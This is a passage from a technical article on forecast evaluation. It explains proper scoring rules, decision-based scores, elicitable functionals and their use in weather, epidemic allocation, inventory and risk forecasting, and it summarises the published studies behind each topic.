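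The two credit systems violate only the first condition, since each has information that the other lacks. Plain error can have the same effect. If the true chance of a flood is 10%, a forecast of 2% adds 0.0064 to the expected Brier score and a forecast of 20% adds 0.0100, so the 2% forecast is better. The same forecasts add 0.084 and 0.037 to the expected log score, so the 20% forecast is better on that score. The 2% forecast misleads users with thresholds between 2% and 10%, and the log score gives those thresholds much more weight than the ones between 10% and 20%, where the 20% forecast misleads users.

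Real forecasts rarely meet all three conditions. Patton compared predictions of US inflation from professional forecasters and from a survey of consumers. The professionals did better on squared error, but the ranking reversed under other scores that also reward an honest forecast of the average. Ehm and colleagues compared nearly the same data threshold by threshold and found the professionals ahead at low inflation thresholds and the consumers ahead at high ones. But the difference was within the margin of error at every threshold, so the reversal may be due to chance.

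Patton concludes that forecasters should know in advance exactly which loss will determine their score. Ehm and colleagues agree that they should when possible, but point out that a national weather service has many kinds of users, and that users' costs are often unknown or confidential.

### Economic value in weather forecasting

Meteorologists already compare AI models across thresholds by plotting relative economic value, which amounts to a rescaled Murphy diagram. *GenCast* focuses on cost-loss ratios of about 0.01 to 0.2, which are typical for severe weather. The Brier score gives most of its weight to higher ratios.

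The baseline was the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs many simulations from slightly different starting points. For a user whose cyclone preparations cost 1% of the loss they prevent, GenCast's forecasts were worth 11% more than the ensemble's one day ahead, 38% more three days ahead and 106% more five days ahead. They were also worth more at other cost-loss ratios, up to a week ahead. As with MW-Nowcast, these figures assume that users have found the best probability threshold for each system.

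Very cautious users, who act on even a small chance of harm, are harder to serve. GenCast's evaluation estimated an event's probability as the share of 50 simulations in which it occurred, so it couldn't distinguish a 0.1% chance from a 1% chance. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) compares newer AI models and finds that they struggle to provide value at cost-loss ratios below 0.01 for several variables, including rain and wind speed.

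A system that gives only a single forecast gives all its users the same yes or no, whatever their thresholds. Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, turned such a system, Aardvark Weather, into an ensemble by adding randomness at two stages. The error of its average forecast fell by 11%, but the gain in economic value was much larger at long range. Ten days ahead, the highest relative economic value at any cost-loss ratio rose from 0.07 to 0.32. These peak values apply to the users each system serves best and don't show how much other users gain. The ensemble was still much less accurate than the European Centre's.

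That accuracy measure, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), also represents a particular mix of users. For temperature, it adds up the Brier scores for "at most 1°C", "at most 2°C" and so on, across all possible levels. It therefore gives equal weight to all temperatures and to all probability thresholds at which users might act, although a farmer protecting crops from frost needs accuracy only near freezing.

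Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, compared the European Centre's ensemble with an AI model, ArchesWeatherGen, on decisions about frost protection, heat protection and wind power. They varied the critical temperatures and the costs of errors, and found that which model was better could change even between similar tasks. Some differences appeared in the decision losses but not in the usual accuracy measures. However, they had to invent plausible costs because they could find no published cost function for any weather-dependent decision, so their results show that the ranking can change but not how often it does for real users.

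### Training one model under five proper rules

The choice of weights may also affect what a model learns. Every strictly proper rule gives the true probability the best expected score, but a model with limited training never reaches that probability, and different rules penalize its remaining errors differently.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and training made the answers that scored better than average more likely. Each copy trained under a different scoring rule: log, Brier, Beta(2,8), Beta(8,8) or the spherical score, whose weights are somewhat higher near ½. They then tested the models on 965 other questions, with five answers to each.

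In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Discrimination is the chance that an event that happened received a higher forecast than one that didn't. It is the only column where higher is better.

| Training rule | Log score | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.5132 | 0.1653 | 0.0434 | 0.7407 |
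| Brier | 0.5185 | 0.1648 | 0.0568 | 0.7511 |
| Spherical | 0.5273 | 0.1680 | 0.0538 | 0.7353 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.5223 | 0.1677 | 0.0449 | 0.7372 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.5536 | 0.1731 | 0.0954 | 0.7366 |
| No training | 0.5585 | 0.1861 | 0.1099 | 0.7248 |

Training under any of the five rules improved the Brier score by more than chance would explain. The differences between the trained models are much less certain. The Brier-trained model beat the log-trained one on the Brier score by only 0.0005, and the main comparison used one training run per rule. When Turtel and colleagues repeated Brier and log training three times each, the log-trained models had the better average Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662). The three Brier-trained runs ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682, a spread more than nine times the 0.0005 gap in the table.

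The results give little support for the idea that a model trained under a given rule does best on that rule. In the main test, only the log- and Brier-trained models led on their own scores. The Beta(8,8)-trained model had the worst Beta(8,8) score of the five. On Beta(2,8), which gives more weight to users with low thresholds, it did worse than the untrained model (0.1093 against 0.1067), even though its Brier score was better. The same reversal appeared when Turtel and colleagues used one answer per question or the median of five. This may be because Beta(8,8) puts so little weight on low thresholds that it barely penalizes a model for confusing a 2% chance with a 10% chance.

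One difference between the log- and Brier-trained models did persist across the three runs. According to a statistical model of the forecasts, the Brier-trained models' forecasts contained more information about the outcomes, while the log-trained models' forecasts had less systematic bias and less random variation. If this holds for other models, log training may suit users who act on a single answer more than users who average several, since averaging can also remove some of the random variation.

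However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. The Beta(8,8)-trained model wrote about 2,700 tokens per answer and the spherical-trained model about 360, so they used very different amounts of computation. Turtel and colleagues also used the same training settings for all five rules, and a rule that did poorly might do better with settings chosen for it.

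## How is a score built from one known decision?

An evaluator who knows which decision a forecast will inform can use the forecast's decision loss as its score, instead of spreading weight over many thresholds. The warehouse owner chose between two actions, but the method works for any number of actions and outcomes.

### From a decision problem to a proper score

Let ℓ(a, y) be the loss from taking action a when the outcome is y. Given a forecast q, let a_q be the action with the lowest expected loss if q is true. The forecast's decision loss is then

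S(q, y) = ℓ(a_q, y)

Suppose a hospital ward can call in up to two extra nurses for a night shift. Each costs $400, and each nurse the ward needs but doesn't have costs $1,200 in delayed care. A forecast gives a 50% chance that the ward will need no extra nurses, a 30% chance that it will need one and a 20% chance that it will need two. If the forecast is true, calling nobody has an expected cost of $840, calling one nurse $640 and calling two $800. The evaluator therefore scores the forecast as if the ward had called one nurse. The loss is $400 if the ward needs one nurse or none, and $1,600 if it needs two.

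The earlier argument that decision loss is proper fits in two lines. Let p be what the forecaster believes, and write E_p for the average over outcomes that follow p:

E_p S(p, Y) = minₐ E_p ℓ(a, Y)

E_p S(q, Y) = E_p ℓ(a_q, Y) ≥ minₐ E_p ℓ(a, Y)

Conversely, every proper scoring rule is the decision loss of some problem, because choosing what to report is a decision, and under a proper rule reporting truthfully is a best choice.

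Like the fruit grower's score, the ward's is not strictly proper. The ward should call a first nurse if the chance of needing at least one is above a third, and a second if the chance of needing two is above a third. A forecast of 10%, 60% and 30% therefore also leads the ward to call one nurse. It gets the same score as the first forecast every night, even though their probabilities of a quiet night differ by a factor of five.

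For strict propriety, different forecasts must lead to different actions, so having a single best action for each forecast isn't enough. If the action is to name a number and the loss is squared error, the best action is always to name the mean. A forecast that is certain of 5 and one that gives 0 and 10 equal chances therefore both lead to the number 5. Squared error does meet the condition for a yes-or-no event coded 1 or 0, because the mean is then the event's probability, and the decision loss is the Brier score.

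### Repairing an improper score

The same construction can fix a score that rewards dishonesty. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018), in *Properization*, treat the report as the action. Given a forecast, the evaluator finds the report that would have the lowest expected score if the forecast were true, and scores that report instead. A forecaster no longer gains by exaggerating, because the evaluator already makes the change that would improve the expected score most.

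Absolute error, for example, rewards forecasters for rounding their probabilities to 0 or 1. Properization rounds the probabilities before scoring them, which turns absolute error into the error rate, a score that is proper but not strictly proper.

Weighting a score by the outcome can reward forecasters for reporting probabilities they don't believe. Suppose an evaluator who cares most about floods multiplies the Brier score by 4 whenever a flood happens. A forecaster who believes the chance is 20% then does best to report 50%. Brehmer and Gneiting note that weighting a proper score by the outcome makes it improper unless the weight is constant. To repair the score, the evaluator can convert each reported probability to the report that does best under the weighted score, so that a report of 20% is scored as 50%. Because different probabilities convert to different numbers, the repaired score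 is strictly proper.

Properization fails when no report is best, as with squared error divided by the variance of the forecast. A forecaster can always lower the expected score by reporting a larger variance, so the evaluator has no best report to substitute. If the evaluator caps the variance, the best report always has the maximum variance, and the properized score is squared error on a different scale, which ignores the uncertainty the forecaster reported.

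### Dividing a limited stock

The allocation score of Gerding and colleagues applies the construction to a more complicated decision. A health agency must divide K units of a resource, such as ventilators, among several places before it knows how many each will need. The loss is the total unmet need. If place i receives xᵢ units and needs yᵢ, its unmet need is yᵢ − xᵢ, or zero if it has enough.

Moving one unit from place i to place j raises expected unmet need by about the chance that i runs short, and lowers it by about the chance that j does. The best division therefore gives every place the same chance of running short. To score a forecast, the evaluator finds the division that would be best if the forecast were true, adds up the need that division would have left unmet, and subtracts the unmet need that perfect foresight could not have prevented.

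In one example, need in two places follows exponential distributions with means of 1 and 4. For these distributions the best division is proportional to the means, so 10 units split into 2 and 8, and each place has a 14% chance of running short. If the places turn out to need 1 and 10, the second is short by 2 units. Perfect foresight would have left it short by 1, so the score is the difference, 1. With only 5 units and the same needs, dividing by the forecast leaves 6 units of need unmet, but so would perfect foresight, and the score is zero.

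A forecast with means of 2 and 8 would lead to the same divisions and get the same scores as one with means of 1 and 4, even though it predicts twice as much need, because only the ratio between places matters. Correcting a forecast in one place can therefore make the decision worse. Suppose the true means are 1 and 4 and there are 10 units. The forecast of 2 and 8 leads to the best division, with an expected unmet need of 0.68. If the forecaster corrects only the first place, the forecast becomes 1 and 8, which changes the division to 1.1 and 8.9 and raises expected unmet need to 0.76. The same correction would improve any strictly proper score that grades each place separately.

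Other decisions that compare cases have the same property. In *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) study a user who selects the k candidates with the highest predicted probabilities from a list of n. Halving every probability changes the Brier and log scores but not the selection. They prove that neither score ranks forecasts by how good the selections are, whatever mix of values of k below n the evaluator assumes.

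### Ranking COVID-19 forecasters by unmet need

Gerding and colleagues applied the allocation score to predictions from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly forecasts from many teams. They used forecasts of daily hospital admissions two weeks ahead for the 50 states and Washington, DC, during the Omicron wave of late 2021 and early 2022. They assumed a hypothetical stock of 15,000 units, with each admission needing one. They compared the results with the hub's usual measure, the weighted interval score, which approximates the CRPS. It penalizes wide prediction intervals and outcomes that fall outside them.

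The table shows avoidable unmet need and the average interval score for some of the models, on one day near the peak and over 13 weeks. The last two rows are benchmarks. One is a forecast that admissions will stay at their latest level, and the other divides the stock by population without using forecasts.

| | Unmet need, January 3 | Interval score, January 3 | Unmet need, 13 weeks | Interval score, 13 weeks |
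|---|---|---|---|---|
| CU-select | 669 | 133 | 502 | 81 |
| Forecast Hub ensemble | 873 | 159 | 389 | 70 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 995 | 91 | 1,473 | 155 |
| JHUAPL-Bucky | 1,358 | 102 | 643 | 112 |
| JHUAPL-SLPHospEns | 1,540 | 129 | 526 | 67 |
| Latest level | 1,175 | 170 | 594 | 93 |
| Population | 865 | – | 464 | – |

On January 3, JHUAPL-Bucky had the second-best interval score of ten models and the third-worst unmet need. Its forecasts were closer to the outcome than CU-select's in many states, but allocating by them would have sent too much to Pennsylvania and Michigan and too little to Florida and California. CU-select's forecasts were too low in most places, which hurt its interval score, but they were closer to the right proportions across states.

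The two rankings were much more alike over the 13 weeks. Their correlation, which would be 1 if they were identical, was about 0.33 for the ten models on January 3 and 0.83 for the nine models that submitted forecasts every week. January 3, near the peak, is therefore an extreme case. The comparison with the population benchmark may matter more to a health agency. Only the hub's ensemble, which combines the teams' forecasts, beat that benchmark over the 13 weeks. An interval score can't be used for this comparison because the benchmark contains no forecast.

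The size of the stock also affects the results. Unmet need on January 3 was highest for stocks close to the actual total of 19,581 admissions, because dividing the stock badly does little harm when there is plenty for everyone or far too little. The ranking of the ten models was fairly stable across stock sizes, but USC-SI_kJalpha fell from third to seventh when Gerding and colleagues averaged over stocks from 200 to 60,000 units.

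These scores were not strictly fair to the forecasters, who did not know they would be scored this way. Each team had submitted 23 quantiles per state, and Gerding and colleagues filled in the rest of each distribution, using normal curves at the extremes. A team that believed extreme need was more likely than those curves implied might have scored better by submitting quantiles it did not believe, so the score as applied is improper. Gerding and colleagues suggest that a hub should announce the decision problem in advance and ask forecasters for their allocations directly. They also point out that their loss treats unmet need as equally harmful everywhere and ignores fairness and later chances to move supplies.

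### Keeping the score sensitive away from the threshold

A forecaster graded only on decision loss has no reason to prefer one report over another if both lead to the same action. The simplest remedy is to add a strictly proper score with any positive weight. If the forecaster reports something other than its actual belief, its expected strictly proper score gets worse and its expected decision loss can't improve, so the combined score is strictly proper.

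The weight on the added part still affects how inaccurate forecasts rank against each other. In the warehouse example, the true flood chance is 10% and the threshold for moving the stock is 8%. If the score is 90% decision loss and 10% Brier score, with losses in units of $100,000, forecasts of 9% and 30% tie on decision loss because both lead the owner to move the stock. The Brier part adds 0.00001 for the first and 0.004 for the second. The 7% forecast adds 0.018 because it leads the owner to leave the stock in place. If the Brier part makes up more than about a third of the mixture, the 7% forecast ranks ahead of the 30% one, even though acting on it gives the owner a higher expected loss.

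Another remedy is to weight a standard score toward the levels that matter. For a quantity such as temperature, let F(z) be the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z. The threshold-weighted CRPS is

∫ (F(z) − 1[y ≤ z])² w(z) dz

where 1[y ≤ z] is 1 if the outcome is at most z and 0 otherwise. This is the ordinary CRPS with a weight w(z) on each level, so a farmer worried about frost could put most of the weight near freezing. Unlike the flood score that counts four times when a flood happens, this score is proper, because the weights apply to the same levels whatever the outcome. It is strictly proper if every level has some weight.

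The farmer may not know which weights to choose. *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value* (Shahroudi, Komisarenko and Kull, 2025) presents a method for learning them from a record of past forecasts, outcomes and the resulting profits or losses. A neural network stretches the outcome scale where errors cost more and compresses it where they cost less, and the method computes the CRPS on the new scale. Training adjusts the stretching until the score predicts the recorded profits and losses as closely as possible. The network may only use transformations that keep the order of outcomes, followed by a linear rescaling, and these restrictions keep the score proper.

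In a test where the recorded losses came from a weighted CRPS with hidden weights, the network recovered the weights almost perfectly, which shows that the fitting works when the network can represent the right answer. A harder test used tuna prices and demand for a seafood distributor that decides each month how much to buy. The network learned from 120 months of data and was tested on the next 24. Kendall's tau measured how well each score agreed with actual profit. It is 1 if two measures put all cases in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite and around 0 if they are unrelated. Averaged over two parts of the data, tau was 0.15 for the ordinary CRPS and 0.73 for the learned score.

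However, this comparison was between months, and all the forecasts came from one type of model. It shows that the learned score can identify months in which forecasts led to poor profits, but not that it would rank competing forecasters correctly, which most evaluations need. The test description also probably contains an error, because it sets the purchase cost at 2.5 times the selling price, so the distributor should never buy anything. Shahroudi and colleagues add that the score may not work for new cases if the past ones were unrepresentative.

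### Training on the decision loss

A developer who knows the decision can also use its loss to train the forecasting model. The traditional approach, "predict, then optimize", is to train a model for general accuracy and then compute the best action from its forecasts. In 2017 Donti, Amos and Kolter instead trained a model through the optimization step, so that it learned from the loss its actions produced. Elmachtoub and Grigas, in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (2022), trained on a substitute for the decision loss. A substitute helps when there are only a few possible actions, because a small change in the forecast then usually leaves the action and the loss unchanged, and the loss itself doesn't indicate how to adjust the model.

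These methods used single-number predictions. *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2026) extends the idea to models that produce a set of possible outcomes, as many AI weather models do. At each training step, the model generates ten samples and an optimizer finds the best action for them. The method then calculates how a small shift in each sample would change that action and its loss, and adjusts the model accordingly. The training objective combines this decision loss with the CRPS.

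An artificial task showed why the mixture is necessary. The outcome had two likely ranges, one of which carried a high loss, and the model trained on the CRPS alone gave that range too little probability. Adding the decision loss moved the probability toward its true value of 40%. Training on the decision loss alone still led to nearly correct actions, but the forecasts drifted to extreme values that looked nothing like the data, because decision loss is not strictly proper and did not penalize them.

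The results on real weather were mixed. In one task, the operator of a wind farm off Norway commits to an amount of power six hours ahead and pays a penalty if the farm delivers less. The worst shortfalls come when the wind is so strong that the turbines shut down, which happens about 5% of the time. With 90% of the weight on the decision loss, one type of model had an 11% lower decision loss in very strong winds. Its overall decision loss barely changed, and it did slightly worse in the range where turbines run at full power.

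The 11% figure may overstate the benefit. Raeth and Ludwig grouped the cases by the wind that actually blew, which gives some outcomes a weight of 1 and others a weight of 0. As in the flood example, this favors a model that exaggerates the chance of the outcomes with weight 1. Exaggeration is probably not the whole explanation, because the model's overall CRPS improved too. In a second task, frost protection in Berlin, training on the decision loss again barely changed the overall decision loss. It made the CRPS worse, but the model more accurately predicted the cost of the decisions based on its forecasts.

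The method also requires a separate model for each decision-maker, and its advantage depends on the amount of training data. On the artificial task, the improvement in decision loss shrank as the training set grew from 400 examples and disappeared at 12,800, by which point the model trained on the CRPS alone had learned enough to produce good decisions. Raeth and Ludwig expect the method to keep helping in weather forecasting, because the most expensive events are rare even in long records.

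## If a system must give one number, which score fits which number?

Many forecasting systems give a single number instead of probabilities. A shop's software predicts that 120 coats will sell next month, and a weather app predicts a high of 31°C. Other outcomes are possible in both cases, so one value has to stand for the whole range. The mean, the median and the most likely value can be far apart, and the score determines which is best to report.

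### Functionals, consistency and elicitability

A functional T assigns a number T(F) to each probability distribution F. The mean and the median are functionals, and so is the 90% quantile, the level that the outcome has a 90% chance of staying below. A scoring function S(x, y) gives a loss to a single-number forecast x when the outcome is y. It is consistent for T if, for every distribution F under consideration and every report x,

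E_F S(T(F), Y) ≤ E_F S(x, Y)

where E_F is the average over outcomes that follow F. It is strictly consistent if no report other than T(F) has an equally low expected loss. A functional is elicitable if at least one scoring function is strictly consistent for it.

These definitions parallel those of proper and strictly proper scoring rules. Given a full probability forecast, an evaluator can compute the functional and score that number. Gneiting (2010) points out in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that this procedure is a proper scoring rule whenever the scoring function is consistent. The score is again a decision loss, where the action is naming a number.

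Whether a score is strictly consistent depends on the distributions under consideration. Squared error, for example, is strictly consistent for the mean among distributions with a finite variance. If the variance is infinite, every report has an infinite expected loss, so no report is better than another.

### Which score fits which number

Squared error fits the mean because

E(x − Y)² = (x − mean)² + variance

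and the report affects only the first term. Leonard Savage showed in 1971 that, under mild conditions, a scoring function is consistent for the mean only if it has the form

φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x)

for some convex function φ. This is the Bregman formula that generates the proper rules for a yes-or-no event, whose mean is its probability. Up to a constant factor, squared error is the only member of the family that depends on nothing but the difference x − y. Taking φ(t) = −log t gives y/x − log(y/x) − 1, which depends only on the ratio of outcome to forecast. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) lists it as the QLIKE score, which economists use for forecasts of how much prices will fluctuate. Under this score, forecasting 10 when the outcome is 20 costs as much as forecasting 100 when the outcome is 200.

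Absolute error, |x − y|, fits the median. More generally, the α-quantile goes with a piecewise linear score:

(1 − α)(x − y) if the forecast is too high, and

α(y − x) if it is too low.

To see why, suppose the forecaster raises x slightly. Per unit of increase, the expected loss rises by 1 − α times the chance that the outcome is below x and falls by α times the chance that it is above. These effects cancel when the outcome has probability α of being below x, so x is the α-quantile. With α = ½, the score is half the absolute error.

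An evaluator can apply any increasing function to both the forecast and the outcome before computing pinball loss, and the score will still fit the same quantile. Under mild conditions, these are the only scores consistent for a quantile. With squared error, such a transformation can change the best report. Taking logarithms first, as evaluators sometimes do with sales figures, changes it from the ordinary mean to the geometric mean, which is lower unless the outcome is certain.

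Expectiles, which Newey and Powell introduced in 1987, combine features of means and quantiles. The τ-expectile goes with an asymmetric squared error, (1 − τ)(x − y)² if the forecast is too high and τ(x − y)² if it is too low. At the τ-expectile,

τ E max(Y − x, 0) = (1 − τ) E max(x − Y, 0)

so it balances how far outcomes fall on either side, whereas a quantile balances how often they do. With τ = ½ it is the mean.

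Huber loss is squared error for small errors and absolute error for large ones:

½(x − y)² if |x − y| ≤ a, and

a|x − y| − ½a² otherwise.

*Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (Taggart, 2022) calls the best report under Huber loss the Huber mean. It approaches the median as the loss's threshold *a* shrinks to zero and the mean as *a* grows. Under an asymmetric version of the loss, the best report approaches a quantile as *a* shrinks and an expectile as *a* grows.

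The table shows how much these numbers can differ. The last column gives the best report when the outcome follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, where larger values are less likely.

| Functional | Loss if too high by d | Loss if too low by d | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | d | d | 0.69 |
| Huber mean, a = 0.6 | d²/2 up to 0.6, then 0.6d − 0.18 | the same | 0.75 |
| Mean | d² | d² | 1.00 |
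| 90% expectile | 0.1d² | 0.9d² | 2.04 |
| 90% quantile | 0.1d | 0.9d | 2.30 |

Taggart's employer, the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, used to ask its forecasters for a day's maximum temperature without saying which number it wanted. A team there started from what it thought the public would tolerate, based on anecdotal evidence. Over five days, five errors of 1°C seemed better than four perfect forecasts and one error of 4°C. Over two days, an error of 9°C and a perfect forecast seemed better than errors of 8°C and 4°C. Absolute error gets the five-day comparison wrong, averaging 1 for the small errors and 0.8 for the single large one. Squared error gets the two-day comparison wrong, averaging 40.5 for the preferred pair and 40 for the other. Huber loss with a = 3 matches both preferences, so the team adopted it, which meant that forecasters should report the Huber mean.

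### How percentage error rewards an absurd forecast

Businesses often divide the error by the outcome, which gives the absolute percentage error, |x − y|/y. In three of the four business surveys that Gneiting lists, between 44% and 52% of respondents used it.

Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset to show what this score rewards. Each value is the square of a normally distributed number with mean zero and a variance that changes from day to day. A "statistician" knows each day's variance, which is also the true mean of that day's value, and reports it. An "optimist" always reports 5, and a "pessimist" always reports 0.05. The long-run average value is 1, so both constant forecasts are poor. The table shows the average losses. Relative error divides the absolute error by the forecast instead of the outcome, and in the last two columns a loss of 1 means 100%. The bottom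 row is for a forecaster who knows each day's variance and reports the number that minimizes the expected loss for that column's score.

| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Percentage error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Best report for the score | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

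On percentage error, the pessimist beats the statistician by a factor of 18. A positive forecast that is too low can't miss by more than 100% of the outcome, while one that is too high can miss by any percentage. This asset is worth almost nothing on some days, and those days account for most of the average loss. The optimist's loss is about 100 times the pessimist's because the optimist's forecast of 5 is 100 times the pessimist's forecast of 0.05. The winning forecast in the bottom row is 0.0000000001 every day, and its average loss is 1.00.

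The pessimist also narrowly beats the statistician on absolute error. Reporting the median minimizes expected absolute error, but the statistician reported the mean, and the median here is only 0.455 times the mean. Reporting the median would have lowered the statistician's loss from 0.97 to 0.86.

Percentage error favors low forecasts on less extreme data too. If demand is equally likely to be 10 or 100, a forecast of 10 has an expected percentage error of 45%, while a forecast of 55, the mean, has an expected error of almost 250%. Dividing by the outcome weights each outcome y by 1/y, so the best report is the median of a distribution in which 10 counts ten times as much as 100. Weighting the Brier score by the outcome distorted flood forecasts in the same way. Percentage error is consistent for this reweighted median, and Gneiting advises businesses to reconsider whether they want that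 number.

### Ordering stock

Suppose a shop must order stock before it knows demand, which follows an exponential distribution with mean 1 (in thousands of units, say). Each missing unit costs 9 and each spare unit costs 1. If the shop orders x, it expects to have x − 1 + e⁻ˣ units to spare and to be e⁻ˣ units short. The expected cost is therefore

C(x) = (x − 1 + e⁻ˣ) + 9e⁻ˣ = x − 1 + 10e⁻ˣ

The slope of this cost is 1 − 10e⁻ˣ, which is zero at x = log 10, or 2.30. Demand then has a 10% chance of exceeding the order, so the best order is the 90% quantile. Its expected cost also happens to be 2.30. Ordering the mean costs 3.68, or 60% more. The mean still scores better on squared error, with an expected loss of 1.00 against 2.70 for the best order.

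The costs determine the quantile. Each additional unit is a cost-loss problem, because ordering it wastes 1 if nobody wants it and saves 9 if somebody does. The unit is worth ordering if the chance of selling it is above 10%. In general, if a missing unit costs u and a spare unit costs v, the best order is the u/(u + v) quantile. The shop's cost is u + v times the piecewise linear score for that quantile.

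The mismatch also affects how forecasts rank when none is exactly right. An order of 3.5 is better for the shop than an order of 1.2, with an expected cost of 2.80 against 3.21, but its squared error is much worse (7.25 against 1.04).

A shop that knows the shape of the demand distribution can convert between the mean and the best order. If demand is exponential, the best order is always 2.30 times the mean. Without knowing the shape, the shop can't work out the best order from the mean alone. If the mean is 1, the best order is 2.30 for exponential demand, but if demand is certain to be 1, the best order is 1 and ordering 2.30 would waste 1.30.

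### Naming the number before asking for it

Someone who asks for a "best estimate" of demand may get a mean from one forecaster, a median from another and a cautious high quantile from a third. Scoring all three with squared error would partly measure how they interpreted the question. Before asking for the forecast, Gneiting recommends either naming the functional and using a score that is consistent for it, or publishing the scoring function and letting forecasters work out their own best reports.

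Fissler and Ziegel (2018), in *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions*, base the choice on what the evaluator knows. An evaluator who knows the actual loss from acting on a wrong forecast should use that loss as the score. Otherwise, the evaluator should name the functional to be forecast. The evaluator should still fix the exact scoring function in advance, because different consistent scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently, and choosing a score after seeing the results can determine which forecast wins.

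These rankings can differ only within limits. Fissler and Ziegel note that, under mild conditions, if two forecasts are on the same side of the true value, a strictly consistent score gives the closer one a lower expected loss. Orders of 1.2 and 3.5 are both above the mean of 1, so every such score for the mean gives 1.2 the lower expected loss. The shop therefore has to ask for the quantile, because replacing squared error with another score for the mean would not help.

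The same applies to training. *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties* (Frongillo and Kash, 2015) describes elicitable functionals as those a model can learn by minimizing an average loss over data. A flexible demand model that minimizes squared error learns the mean, and more data will only improve its estimate of the mean. If the shop wants the model to output the order quantity itself, it should train the model on the piecewise linear score with α = 0.9.

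An evaluator may have good reasons to use several scores at once. If those scores fit different functionals, Gneiting recommends letting forecasters submit a separate number for each.

### What no scoring function can elicit alone

Some functionals have no strictly consistent scoring function. In a 1985 thesis, Osband found a condition that every elicitable functional must satisfy. If two distributions have the same value of the functional, any mixture of them must have that value too. In a mixture, the toss of a possibly biased coin decides which of the two distributions the outcome comes from. The condition means that the functional's level sets are convex.

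Ziegel (2013), in *Coherence and elicitability*, gives a proof that takes one line. Let t be the shared value for distributions F and G, let S be strictly consistent, and let M be the mixture that uses F with probability λ. For any other report x,

E_M S(t, Y) = λ E_F S(t, Y) + (1 − λ) E_G S(t, Y) < λ E_F S(x, Y) + (1 − λ) E_G S(x, Y) = E_M S(x, Y)

The report t is best under both F and G, so it is also best when a coin flip selects between F and G.

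The variance fails this test. An outcome certain to be 0 has variance 0, and so does one certain to be 10, but if a fair coin decides between 0 and 10, the variance is 25. A score that made 0 the best report in both certain cases would also make 0 the best report for the coin toss, so no scoring function can elicit the variance alone. The variance also fails the test when no outcome is certain. An equal mixture of two normal distributions with means 0 and 10, each with variance 1, has variance 26.

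If everyone already knows the mean, squared error can elicit the variance, because the variance is then the average squared distance from a known number. The two certain outcomes cause the problem because they have different means.

Expected shortfall, which banks use to measure risk, fails in a similar way. It is the average loss in a chosen share of the worst cases, such as the worst 10%. Suppose one investment is sure to lose $10 million, while another has a 5% chance of losing $20 million and otherwise loses nothing. In its worst 10% of cases, the second investment loses $20 million half the time and nothing the other half, so both investments have an expected shortfall of $10 million. If a fair coin decides between them, there is a 2.5% chance of losing $20 million and a 50% chance of losing $10 million, and the expected shortfall is $12.5 million.

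Gneiting used Osband's condition to prove that expected shortfall, which was already popular in finance, is not elicitable. The alternative, value at risk, is a quantile of the loss. It is elicitable, but it does not depend on how bad the losses beyond the quantile are, and the value at risk of two merged portfolios can exceed the sum of their separate values at risk. Risk measures that avoid this second problem and meet a few other requirements are called coherent. Ziegel showed that among measures that depend only on the distribution of losses, expectiles, which include the mean, are the only ones that are both coherent and elicitable.

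When there are finitely many outcomes, the mode, or most likely value, is elicitable with a score of 0 for naming the right outcome and 1 for naming a wrong one. For continuous quantities, the mode has no strictly consistent score, even though it satisfies Osband's condition. *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler, 2021) proves this even for smooth distributions with a single peak.

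Their proof uses distributions that are almost flat. Suppose one spreads its probability nearly evenly between 0 and 10, with a slight peak at 3. A strictly consistent score must give the report 3 a lower expected loss than the report 7. If the slight peak is at 7 instead, the order must reverse. As the peaks shrink, both distributions approach the same flat one, so the two reports must have equal expected losses under it. The argument works for every interval that contains both peaks. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler extend it to show that the expected loss can't depend on the report, so no strictly consistent score exists.

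Graders often mark a numerical answer as correct if it is within some distance c of the outcome. This rule rewards reporting the midpoint of the interval of width 2c that is most likely to contain the outcome. The midpoint approaches the mode as c shrinks, and for a skewed distribution it can be a poor guide to action. With exponential demand and a tolerance of 0.25, the most likely interval runs from 0 to 0.5, so the best report under this rule is 0.25. A shop that ordered that amount would have an expected cost of 7.04, about three times the minimum.

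### Asking for several numbers together

An evaluator who wants the variance can ask for the mean as well. The mean of Y and the mean of Y² are both elicitable, and the variance is the mean of Y² minus the square of the mean. If the forecaster reports a mean m and a variance v, the evaluator can score them by

(m − y)² + (v + m² − y²)²

Both squared errors are lowest in expectation when m and v are correct.

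This method relies on converting the two numbers into two others that are each elicitable. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, showed that some pairs are elicitable without such a conversion. A quantile and the expected shortfall beyond it are jointly elicitable under mild conditions, although expected shortfall alone is not. This disproved Frongillo and Kash's conjecture that a non-elicitable functional generally could not become elicitable as part of a pair without such a conversion.

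Frongillo and Kash then found a general construction that explains both pairs. Take any decision with a positive loss ℓ(a, y), and ask the forecaster for the best action a together with its expected loss r. One score that elicits both is

log r + ℓ(a, y)/r

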